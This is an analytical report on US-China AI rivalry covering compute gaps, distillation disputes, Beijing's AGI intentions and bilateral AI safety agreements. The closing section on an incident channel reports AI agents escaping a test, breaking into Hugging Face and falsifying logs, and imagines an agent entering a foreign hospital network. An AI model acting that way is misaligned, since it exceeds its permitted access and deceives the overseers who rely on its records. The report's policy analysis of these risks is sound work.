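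Chinese companies look extraordinarily efficient partly because they are efficient and partly because the investment figures leave a lot out. The figures cover only private investment, so they exclude Chinese state money, as Cai pointed out. Research is also cheaper in China, where leading laboratories pay about an eighth of American salaries, according to Qian. The same money therefore hires more researchers in China than in the United States, though it doesn't buy more Nvidia chips. DeepSeek also had a much smaller staff than Anthropic, about a twentieth the size at the end of 2025.

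Colin Kahl estimates that American companies have about seven times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and Lin Junyang estimates that American laboratories have 10 to 100 times as much as Chinese ones. These estimates don't contradict each other, because Kahl compares countries and Lin compares laboratories. Neither is precise enough to determine the difference for a particular model.

Commentators often mention three other Chinese strengths, and Qian thinks none of them makes up for the shortage of chips.

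- Electricity: China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Cheap power helps a company run less efficient chips, but it can't replace advanced ones.
- Talent: Moonshot's founder and Tencent's chief AI scientist both returned from the United States, but most of their peers stayed. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
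- Data: Only about 1.1 percent of the web is in Chinese, and large Chinese platforms keep outsiders from collecting their content. Laboratories in both countries therefore train mostly on the same Western pages.

### How models can be close with so much less computing power

Diminishing returns are the main reason a large gap in computing power can produce a lag of only months. ChinaTalk notes that each further step in ability takes several times as much computing power as the last. Suppose, for simplicity, that each step takes ten times as much. A laboratory with a tenth of its rival's computing power would then be one step behind. If the leader takes seven months to advance one step, the lag is seven months.

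A country's total computing power also overstates how much goes into any one model. Companies divide their chips between training, experiments and serving customers, and the United States has more frontier companies sharing its total. A Chinese company can train one large model by concentrating its chips on it, but this can leave too few for everything else. Moonshot's K3 fits this pattern. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any recent flagship model from Z.ai or DeepSeek, and Moonshot soon had to suspend new subscriptions.

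Some of the computing power is also outside China. Moonshot rents most of the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign providers, a person with knowledge of the company told Reuters in the report carried by The Business Times. This let it use advanced Nvidia chips without importing them, so counting only the chips inside China would have made its models look more surprising than they were. The licences that Washington began to require in November apply above roughly the power of 750 H100 chips, and Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for newer Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

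Chinese engineers have also found ways to use less computing power. When Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November, it said a new design let the model, which has 750 billion parameters, perform as well as one with two or three trillion. This is the company's own claim, but it is consistent with the savings Kyle Chan described.

Finally, following takes fewer resources than leading, which ChinaTalk illustrates with a comparison to cyclists. Training data is one example. Companies increasingly improve models after their initial training by having them practise on specialised problems. Qian cites an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that this later stage took about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power in early 2024 and will take 55 percent by late 2026. Chinese laboratories still buy specialised data for this stage, but they can also get some of it from American models, which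 is the most disputed of the explanations.

### Who accuses whom of distillation

American companies and the US government accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models on a huge scale. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation campaigns, and it named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among those responsible. OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot, according to The Business Times. The Korea Times reported that on 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency jointly accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation.

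Anthropic is in the best position to see who uses its models, but outsiders can't check how it traced the exchanges to particular companies. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much a model learned from them.

Chinese researchers have described using American models to train Chinese ones in papers that anyone can check. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which The Straits Times published. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

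These papers show that distillation is common in China and that some researchers saw no need to hide it. But they cover small projects and smaller models, so they provide little evidence about how Moonshot trained K3. The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

Distillation itself is legal and common in other countries. The dispute is about permission, since OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, American officials told Chinese regulators that some of the distillation could be intellectual property theft. According to an American official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique, said it was open to acting against theft, and promised nothing specific. Later that month, Treasury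 Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over "covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks".

Defenders of Chinese companies also point out that Americans build on Chinese models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers have done so for their own products, including the maker of Cursor, a programming tool whose model started from a Chinese open-weight one. This rebuts the claim that only China borrows, but it doesn't answer the accusation, because developers who release their weights invite others to build on them and Anthropic does not.

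Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic. Moonshot told China's *National Business Daily* in July that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation. The Decoder suggests that K3's poor results at hacking support Kratsios. They might, because the public versions of American models refuse advanced hacking requests, so a model distilled from them would learn little about hacking. But K3 would also have done badly if Moonshot had trained it less on hacking, and the test results can't show which explanation is right.

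A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters in November that American defences had slowed its work and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. If this is right, Moonshot does distil, but K3's performance could still have come mainly from its architecture, as the company claims. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

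ChinaTalk estimates that following American companies cuts China's lag by about half, from 13 or 14 months to six or seven. Following includes more than distillation, so distillation alone must account for only part of that reduction. Even if it were 14 months behind, China would have a capable AI industry of its own.

In their December post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China can do with its own chips, researchers and data from what it gets from the United States, including smuggled chips and distillation. They think this distinction matters more than the current lag for deciding whether American companies could safely slow down.

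The new restrictions may help show how much Chinese progress has depended on American inputs. The Business Times reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 could slip to early 2027 or later, and one person familiar with Moonshot expected Kimi K4 around the middle of the year. If both come out late and well behind the American models of the time, American inputs probably mattered a great deal. If they come out close to the frontier anyway, Moonshot's account of its own success will be much more convincing. But Washington restricted overseas computing power just as American companies were getting better at blocking distillation, so a delay alone won't show which of these slowed China more.

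## Whether Beijing is trying to reach AGI first

The months-long gap between Chinese and American AI could mean that China is losing a race to AGI or that its government mostly wants something else, so analysts look at Beijing's plans and spending to tell which. The evidence up to the autumn of 2026 suggests that Beijing wants to lead the world in AI and supports some research on AGI, but has not organised a push to reach AGI before the United States. The strongest argument against this reading comes from the plans themselves, and much of it depends on how one phrase is translated.

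### What the plans contain

In the opening lines of its 2017 AI plan, the State Council wrote that China should build a first-mover advantage (先发优势) in AI. It also called AI a new focus of international competition. But it meant AI as a whole, which in 2017 had little to do with chatbots or AGI.

China's AI+ Initiative of August 2025 sets targets for how widely AI is used. It aims for a penetration rate (普及率) of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030 for "new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications". (Terminals are devices such as phones and robots, and agents are programs that carry out tasks on their own.) The aim for 2035 is an "intelligent economy and intelligent society" (智能经济和智能社会). A penetration rate measures how many people or companies use a technology, so China could meet the first two targets with the models it already has.

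Gong Ke, who directs an institute for AI strategy at Nankai University, told an audience at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that they would not find a word about AGI in the State Council's document. According to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, he added that the government understands the importance of AGI but puts more emphasis on adoption. A presenter from China's state broadcaster chaired the panel, and its message suited Beijing, but anyone can check whether the document mentions AGI.

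AGI does appear in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature approved two months later. A passage on models and algorithms encourages work on agents, robots and other techniques, then calls for "exploring development paths for general AI" (探索通用人工智能发展路径). It gives no date, budget or measure of success.

The planners use much stronger language about other technologies. They call for "extraordinary measures" (超常规措施) to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI is left off that list and appears in the next passage, alongside quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy. The commanding heights they want to seize in AI are those of its industrial application (人工智能产业应用制高点). They propose only to study whether there is a sound case for building (论证) the very large computing clusters that an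 attempt at AGI would probably need.

AI has nevertheless become a much higher priority. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the previous five-year plan. Johanna Costigan notes in the same forum that the government's annual work report, published that month, did not mention AGI. She argues that AGI was important enough to include in a plan that runs to 2030 but not urgent enough for the work report, which sets out the plan for 2026.

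### One phrase with two meanings

Costigan translates 通用人工智能 as "general-purpose AI", which concerns how many uses a system has. She contrasts it with American definitions of AGI, which usually compare a system with human intelligence. Chinese industry often uses the phrase in her sense. In June 2024 the trade newspaper 中国电子报 (China Electronics News, 2024) wrote that AI had entered the stage of 通用人工智能 "represented by large models". A state research institute, 中国电子信息产业发展研究院 (2025), used sales of large language models to describe the size of the 通用人工智能 industry. Neither could have meant a machine that matches people at most cognitive tasks, because no such machine was on sale.

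The party's leaders first used the phrase 通用人工智能 in the spring of 2023, when the Politburo called for its development. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 between a believer and a sceptic about a Chinese race to AGI, discusses what the phrase meant. A few months after the meeting, a commentary in People's Daily described 通用人工智能 as AI that can do many tasks, as opposed to specialised AI, and said it was still at an early stage. The sceptic also points out that ChatGPT had come out only a few months before the Politburo met, so its members may mostly have been thinking of large language models. The believer replies that almost everyone was talking about AGI at the time, so the Politburo must have discussed human-level AI.

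The wording of the five-year plan supports both readings. In the next sentence, the planners contrast 通用大模型 with models for particular industries, and there 通用 clearly means "general-purpose". But every large Chinese technology company was already selling general-purpose models in 2026, so it would be odd to explore paths towards them. The planners probably meant something more capable than today's models, without committing themselves to the American idea of AGI. Officials may also find the ambiguity useful, since a laboratory that wants to build AGI and a ministry that wants better hospital software can both cite the same sentence in support.

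### The Jamestown Foundation's case

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) makes the most detailed argument that China is pursuing AGI. Matthew Johnson is a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, the Washington think tank that published the article on 1 October 2025. He argues that AGI was an implicit aim in 2017, that local governments then tested policies for pursuing it, and that national leaders made it an explicit goal in 2025.

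His local evidence is the strongest. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which was set up to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. In May 2023 the city promised to pool computing power from several cloud providers, pay for research on large models, and explore new paths to 通用人工智能 through robots and systems that imitate the brain. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI and helped run a competition with more than 300 teams. Some winners could get subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up in the province. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened an AGI software centre in 2024, and Shanghai started its own programme in April 2025.

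All this is more than a slogan, but the sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate points out that the details of the local plans are mostly about health care, government services, city management and self-driving cars.

Johnson's national evidence is weaker. He quotes two phrases from the 2017 plan to show that AGI was a goal from the start. One contains 通用人工智能, but it refers to mathematical models and theory. The other calls for AI with "strong generalization capabilities" (泛化能力), the standard term for performing well on data a model hasn't seen before, which engineers want even in a program that only recognises faces. Johnson later writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term 通用人工智能, which contradicts his own quotation.

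Johnson's evidence from 2025 has a similar problem. In June the industry ministry told officials to plan for both general-purpose large models (通用大模型) and models for particular industries, and he concludes that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy. But the ministry was distinguishing general-purpose models from specialised ones, as the five-year plan does. He also links the AI+ Initiative's targets for agents and devices to AGI, but those targets concern how widely people use such products.

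The five-year plan came out five months after his article and partly supports him. The planners included 通用人工智能 in words very close to those the city of Beijing had used in 2023, so he was right that the idea was moving from local to national policy. It is much more doubtful that the idea has become "central", because the planners wrote so little about it.

Johnson's more interesting claim is that Beijing pursues both AGI and diffusion because each helps the other. Useful products bring in money and political support for research, and better models make better products. If he is right, evidence that Beijing cares about diffusion is not evidence against its wanting AGI. The way to test whether Beijing prioritizes AGI is to look at cases where AGI conflicted with diffusion or some other aim. Beijing has repeatedly put something else first. Baidu showed its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 but waited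 months for regulators to finish their rules and license it for the public. Beijing has also limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would have had good reason to avoid both delays.

### Why most analysts see diffusion as the priority

Beijing has practical reasons to want AI in ordinary use soon. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, says Beijing hopes AI will ease problems that include a property crisis, an ageing population and weak consumer confidence. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, he argues that the Party is betting on widespread use of AI to transform the whole economy. He also warns that if the plan succeeds, it could destroy jobs faster than the state can manage, including the graduate jobs that young people study for years to get. The State Council has asked for assessments of the risk to employment.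 If Chinese leaders worry about what present-day AI will do to the labour market, they have reason to be wary of a system that could do most office work.

VandeHei (2026), an American journalist, identifies control as another motive. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, he reports that Chinese officials want AI they can "monitor and steer" at every level of the economy. An AI system that surpassed people would be hard for anyone to steer, including the Communist Party.

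These priorities may change. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that Beijing has alternated between control and growth since 2017, depending on how strong it thought China's technology and economy were. The argument is about regulation, but it is a reason to treat any account of Beijing's goals as specific to its period.

Another argument for the diffusion view is that Beijing has not reacted more strongly to the American lead in AI. At an event in Washington in spring 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why that lead hadn't done more damage to US-China relations. He said that if he were Xi and believed what American laboratories say about AI, he would find the lead almost intolerable. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI 2025) answered that Chinese policymakers are far more concerned with near-term uses of AI. This is persuasive,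 because a government that expected a rival to gain lasting dominance within a few years would have strong reasons to take risks. However, Xi may believe the laboratories but see no response that would leave China better off.

The journal American Affairs calls Beijing's desire for international leadership in AI "beyond dispute" but argues that Beijing measures success differently from Americans, who look at test scores, data centres and when AGI will arrive. Beijing could achieve the leadership it wants through factories and free models even if an American company reached AGI first, unless AGI gave its owner the decisive advantage that some Americans expect.

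### What company leaders say, and what they can spend

The heads of several Chinese AI companies want AGI. Their quotations in ChinaTalk's debate, all from early 2025 or before, are hard to read as meaning only "general-purpose" AI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said "Our destination is AGI". Tang Jie of Z.ai spoke of researching superintelligence and of an "aim to lead the world". Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Robin Li of Baidu was among those who disagreed, saying that the most powerful AI was far from AGI and that nobody yet knew how to reach it.

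Eddie Wu of Alibaba has made the strongest statements about AGI. In early 2025 he called it his company's ultimate goal and defined it as AI that can do more than 80 percent of what humans can. His reason was commercial. Wages make up about half of the world's economic output, so he expected AGI to create the world's largest industry. Johnson reports that by September 2025 Wu was calling AGI a certainty and had made artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Johnson takes this as a sign of what the party-state believes, but Wu's statements are better evidence about Alibaba than about Beijing, because he sells cloud computing and forecasts of enormous demand help his business.

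Some Chinese developers continued to talk about AGI in 2026, with more attention to safety. In August, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that Liang and Tang had both recently discussed AGI in public and stressed long-term development, safety testing and responsible release. Kyle Chan, writing for Brookings earlier in the year, still regarded Liang and Wu as exceptions among Chinese developers. At Davos, Dowson Tong of Tencent said that people tend to imagine AGI as "one big supersystem", whereas his customers use many kinds of models for different purposes.

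Chinese companies have much less money to pursue these hopes. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend more than 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) on cloud and AI hardware over three years, more than it had spent in the previous ten. That is about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon alone spent $77.8 billion in 2024. Chan puts the AI spending announced by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at $650 billion, which averages roughly nine times Alibaba's yearly figure per company. These sums also pay for ordinary cloud services, so they overstate spending on AGI. Zhang Yutong, Moonshot's president, said at Davos that her company had used 1 percent of the leading laboratories' resources to build comparable models. Even if that is true, it suggests that Moonshot would do more with greater resources.

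Limited funding for AGI in China doesn't prove a lack of interest in building it. Chinese founders talk about AGI much as American founders do, and the clearest difference between them is how much money investors and the state have given them. Liang complained that Chinese investors wanted quick profits, and DeepSeek relied on its parent company, High-Flyer, for all its funds.

### Scientists who expect another route

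Some Chinese scientists are trying to reach AGI by means other than ever-larger language models. The best known is Zhu Songchun, a computer-vision expert who taught in Los Angeles before returning to China in 2020 to found and run BIGAI. According to the institute's brochure, he also directs a national key laboratory for general AI at Peking University, and the education ministry supports his programme for training researchers. In 2024 the institute introduced its showpiece, a virtual little girl named Tong Tong, which it calls the world's first 通用智能人, or "general intelligent person". Zhu clearly uses 通用 in the human-like sense, so the state supports at least one serious attempt at AGI as Americans understand it.

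A CSET report on AI in Wuhan argues that Americans could miss Chinese attempts to reach AGI because they look at data and chips. As early as 2021, scientists in Beijing proposed supplementing large models with agents that learn by interacting with their surroundings, an approach known in Chinese as 具身 (embodiment). Wuhan is testing a version of it, with plans to extend it nationwide.

The argument from spending therefore depends on what AGI requires. If it requires hundreds of thousands of chips in one place, their absence is good evidence that China isn't trying to reach AGI first. If it requires robots and agents at work in real cities, an attempt at AGI would look much like the AI+ Initiative. But on that assumption, almost any Chinese use of AI would count as a step towards AGI, and nothing Beijing did could show that it had other aims. If officials chose test sites for what scientists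 could learn there, and accepted lower economic returns, that would be better evidence that Beijing was pursuing AGI.

Doubts about language models also help to explain why Beijing has not bet everything on them. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found these doubts among most of the government's influential advisers in 2025. An adviser who thinks today's methods won't produce AGI has little reason to recommend an enormous data centre, even if he wants AGI very much.

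### What a state programme would look like

China has run a programme of this kind before. Under the slogan "two bombs, one satellite", Mao's government concentrated scarce scientists and money on nuclear weapons and a satellite. A similar programme for AGI would probably involve concentrated computing power, a central budget and secrecy, and only the first two would leave much public evidence.

Beijing is pooling computing power, but apparently to reduce waste rather than to concentrate chips for one huge training run. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explains in DigiChina's forum that the national computing network sends work to data centres with spare capacity, and that the five-year plan also aims to stop local officials from building data centres nobody needs. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate points out that, by one estimate, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough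 for several clusters of 100,000, but they ended up scattered among small sites. The shortage of chips can't fully explain this, since Beijing could have gathered some of them together. Many were probably unsuitable for training a frontier model, though, and companies had already bought them for other work.

The Chinese state has invested heavily in AI but has not concentrated the money on AGI. Economists estimate that state-guided funds invested more than $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to a New York Times report relayed by the Greek site Enikos. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years, but this was for everything from chips and algorithms to robots and new materials. *La strategia cinese per l'IA* (Miele, 2026) puts the national AI fund that Beijing set up that year at $8.2 billion, and that fund also covers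 applications. The latest round of Beijing's chip fund is nearly six times as large. More chips would help an AGI project, but they would also help the army, car makers and everyone else who fears American export controls.

The funds that officials did label 通用人工智能 went to small projects. In one round of funding after the Politburo's 2023 meeting, the industry ministry wanted data centres with 1,024 advanced processors by 2025. At the time, American companies were building clusters about a hundred times that size.

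Beijing mostly makes it profitable for companies to do what it wants, rather than running a project itself. Charles Sun of Yale describes in DigiChina's forum how this works for chips. The finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent price advantage for domestic products when government offices compare bids, and some data centres that use Chinese processors reportedly pay half the usual price for electricity. Z.ai adapted its models to Chinese chips before the five-year plan was final, because public contracts increasingly depended on it. In Sun's account, the state does not tell companies which models to build.

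Whether China has a secret AGI programme is harder to judge. Liang's and Yang's companies publish their models' weights and explain their methods in technical reports, whereas a secret programme would require them to keep both private. The army or a state laboratory could be running a separate project, and nobody can rule that out by reading published plans. But such a project would need thousands of the best chips and many of the best engineers, and China's leading companies would probably notice losing them.

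### Whether 2026 changed Beijing's view

Chinese leaders spoke more sharply about AI as the year went on. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI the "core engine" of a new technological revolution and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) described Beijing as unwilling to slow down while it was behind. Also in September, the government published a five-year plan for the electronics industry. According to CursDeGuvernare's *Planul pe 5 ani al Chinei privind AI și cipurile*, the plan aims for an overwhelming advantage over foreign competitors by 2030 in products such as chips and advanced computing, and for much more computing power. The language is competitive, but the goal is still control of an industry. The plan also brings back adoption targets for new devices, which now include humanoid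 robots.

Beijing also takes dangerous AI more seriously than its industrial plans suggest. In the 2025 edition of its safety framework, China's internet regulator warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. The 2026 edition added that AI was increasingly capable of deception. The regulator evidently thinks something like AGI is possible, though it may not think AGI is near. Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told Mint's reporters that such a threat still seemed distant.

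After Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence", a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China "respects the U.S. formulation", according to *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The ministry kept the ordinary term in its own statements, so the remark is better evidence of diplomatic courtesy after a successful summit than of Beijing's beliefs about AI. The scholar Jiang Yuhao criticised the change in an article for a Chinese policy journal, which *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) summarises. He argued that a new name would not solve AI's real problem, which is that huge investment has done little for productivity outside the technology industry.

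Lower-level officials did not make public any new instructions. On 31 July, Chongqing adopted an AI plan through 2030 that repeats the national target of 90 percent for devices and agents. A week later, 中国电子报 (2026) still described the AI+ Initiative as led by applications and listed the shortage of computing power among the obstacles.

That shortage could make Beijing's intentions harder to judge. If the November US rules leave Chinese companies with too few chips, the government may have to decide who gets them, whether or not it believes in AGI. Pooling chips would then be weak evidence that Beijing is racing to build AGI. The evidence would be much stronger if Beijing built the very large clusters it is now only studying, reserved them for one or two laboratories, and made hospitals and factories wait for chips.

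## What the two governments have agreed on AI risk

Between May 2024 and November 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed that humans must control nuclear weapons, that officials should hold talks on AI, and that each side should have a way to warn the other about accidents. After the two countries' leaders met in Shenzhen, American officials announced a further agreement on human involvement in military decisions. Most of these agreements are promises to talk, and none of them limits which models either country may train.

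### From Geneva to Busan

The two governments first held talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, following up on a summit between Presidents Xi and Biden in San Francisco. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), officials had professional and constructive exchanges about the risks and global governance of AI. Diplomats often describe talks this way when they have agreed on nothing. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that the meeting stalled, and they want both countries to send senior officials and technical experts next time.

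The one substantive result of the Biden years came in Lima in November 2024, when Xi and Biden affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina credits the Geneva talks for this, which may be right, though the two leaders could have agreed on it without them. The commitment covers the decision to launch but not the software that supplies a leader with intelligence and advice, where Qi Haotian of Peking University thinks much of the danger lies. It also required little change from either government, since neither was proposing to let a machine start a nuclear war. Its main value is that it gives later negotiators agreed wording to build on.

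The talks then stopped, and a second round did not get onto the agenda after Trump returned to office in January 2025. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, that autumn, and Sun Chenghao writes in Xiao and colleagues' collection that both sides said afterwards they would continue mutually beneficial cooperation on AI. Sun takes this as a sign that Republican and Democratic administrations alike see a need to engage China. It is weak evidence, because the only official AI dialogue had stalled and the two governments didn't agree to restart it until the following May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) begins its list of Chinese commitments with those on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and retaliation against American chip companies.

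### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had held constructive exchanges on AI and "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" (gov.cn). Guo gave no date or agenda.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Fudan University's writers point out that this focus on non-state actors shifts the discussion from military rivalry to a threat both governments can condemn, such as criminals using a frontier model to attack the financial system. Guo mentioned neither a protocol nor non-state actors.

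Beijing would also find Bessent's aim hard to accept. Anyone, including criminals, can download open-weight models, so keeping the best ones from criminals would mean restricting what Chinese companies release. In an interview reported by Reuters, Bessent also said that the United States would "put in U.S. best practices and U.S. values" and "roll those out to the world". Beijing is unlikely to agree to this because it wants global rules to come from bodies in which it has an equal say.

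Analysts disagree about whether the talks should cover chips. Writers at Fudan University call chip sales the most easily verified test of each side's sincerity. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models, and have officials compare technical practices without negotiating. Their approach is more likely to survive a trade dispute, but it can't produce a commitment that would require a significant sacrifice from either government.

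Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University also wants to start with technical subjects, though her list is longer. In her August article for Foreign Policy, she suggests that the two governments identify types of critical infrastructure to protect, draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activity, and set up a joint working group on problems such as how to test models before release. She thinks that protecting children and preparing workers for automation may be the easiest subjects politically. She also criticises her own government, which is unusual for a CISS scholar. She writes that Beijing had not published an agenda or specific objectives for the talks, and so left Washington to propose many of the topics.

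### Two texts from the Washington summit

In early September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that Bessent would lead the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump's return. The two teams discussed AI on the weekend before the Washington summit, but as part of trade consultations, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026). The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

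After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on the 25th, and Xinhua published the Chinese text on the 26th. In the Chinese version, AI is the seventh of eight points and takes up three sentences.

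| Subject | White House text | Chinese text, in translation |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | the two countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | the two sides agreed to establish (同意建立) a China-U.S. AI dialogue |
| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits (风险和惠益) |
| Next session | by November 2026 | in November 2026 |
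| Incidents | a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | the two sides agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents (人工智能事件) |
| Name | both sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence" | no mention |

The first four rows match closely, which suggests that negotiators had agreed on the wording. "Established" makes the dialogue sound more fully set up than "agreed to establish" does, but both governments mentioned a "next" session, so they apparently counted the September talks as the first. Neither government explained what would count as an incident.

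After the eight points, Xinhua reported that the two militaries had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. This sentence got less attention and doesn't mention AI, but if an autonomous weapon misfired near a foreign ship, officers would probably need the military crisis channel before the AI one.

The Trump administration quickly set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote on X that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the two governments could achieve given their relationship (VOA).

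### The dispute over the name

The two texts conflict only on the name. After the talks, Trump posted that Xi "seemed to like" the term "super intelligence". The White House went further and wrote in its text that both sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese foreign ministry did not confirm that Xi had agreed to anything. In a statement that Mint quotes in English, it said that it respected the American wording, that AI was still developing, and that all parties could discuss the matter further.

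Boursorama's *La Chine et les États-Unis conviennent de lancer un dialogue sur l'IA* likely gave readers of French a warmer impression by saying that Beijing *appréciait* (appreciated) Washington's use of the new term. Appreciating the term is stronger than respecting another government's choice of words, and harder to reconcile with the Chinese text, which uses the ordinary word for AI throughout.

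The dispute has had no practical effect so far, because the Trump administration uses "SI" for all AI. It could matter if officials write a binding definition of an "SI incident". Superintelligence normally means a system far more capable than people, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could argue that the model involved was not superintelligent. The negotiators could prevent this by listing the kinds of event they mean and using neither name.

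### How an incident channel would work

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that some people have likened the planned channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Setting up such a line is easy, but it is harder to make sure that someone in Washington learns of an AI accident in California soon enough to call Beijing.

If an AI agent escaped from a test at an American company and got into a Chinese hospital's network, the company would first have to notice and then tell the US government. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that both countries would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such a rule, a company that fears lawsuits or a fall in its share price has good reason to stay quiet. Even an honest company may be slow to find out what happened. The agents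 that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs, the records investigators would normally check first.

The government then has to decide whether the accident is serious enough to report abroad. The proposals so far would set the threshold in different places:

- Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country.
- Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.
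- The American proposal in September covered incidents that count as threats to national security.

An agent that entered a foreign health database and did no damage would meet the first test but not the second. Whether it met the third would depend on who was judging. A low threshold would give both sides practice. Officials who exchange several minor notices a year will know whom to call, and each government can compare what the other reports with what it finds on its own networks. But a low threshold would also make each government admit many embarrassing failures by its own companies. If the threshold is high, officials who have never spoken might have to make their first serious use of the channel during a crisis.

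Each side must also have someone who can understand the message. Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Xiao describes the problem as an "expertise-authority gap": companies, universities and safety researchers know the most about frontier models, but only governments can make policy or handle a national crisis. Since neither country has finished building its AI safety institutions, she suggests naming emergency contact points in the relevant agencies first and adding formal procedures later. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says news of the worst incidents, such as one in a nuclear command system, should reach both leaders quickly.

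The last difficulty is how much to reveal. A useful warning would include which systems the agent had entered and how to stop it, but these details could also expose an unrepaired security flaw or a secret model. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. Under Qi's proposal, each side would report the time, the damage and its confidence about the cause. This would avoid some of the risk because neither side would have to explain how the model works.

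Xiao would also include notices about vulnerabilities in AI products. A recent case shows the problems that can arise without a channel for them. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. The word "backdoor" suggests that someone built the weakness in deliberately. If officials had first asked privately whether the flaw was an accident, they might have avoided a public accusation, or at least had better grounds for making one.

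No communication channel can prove that an incident was an accident, because a government could launch an attack and then call to blame a runaway AI agent. The government receiving the call would still need to investigate for itself, and should keep defending its networks while it waits for an explanation. A prompt call would help most when the incident really was an accident and the victim was about to retaliate.

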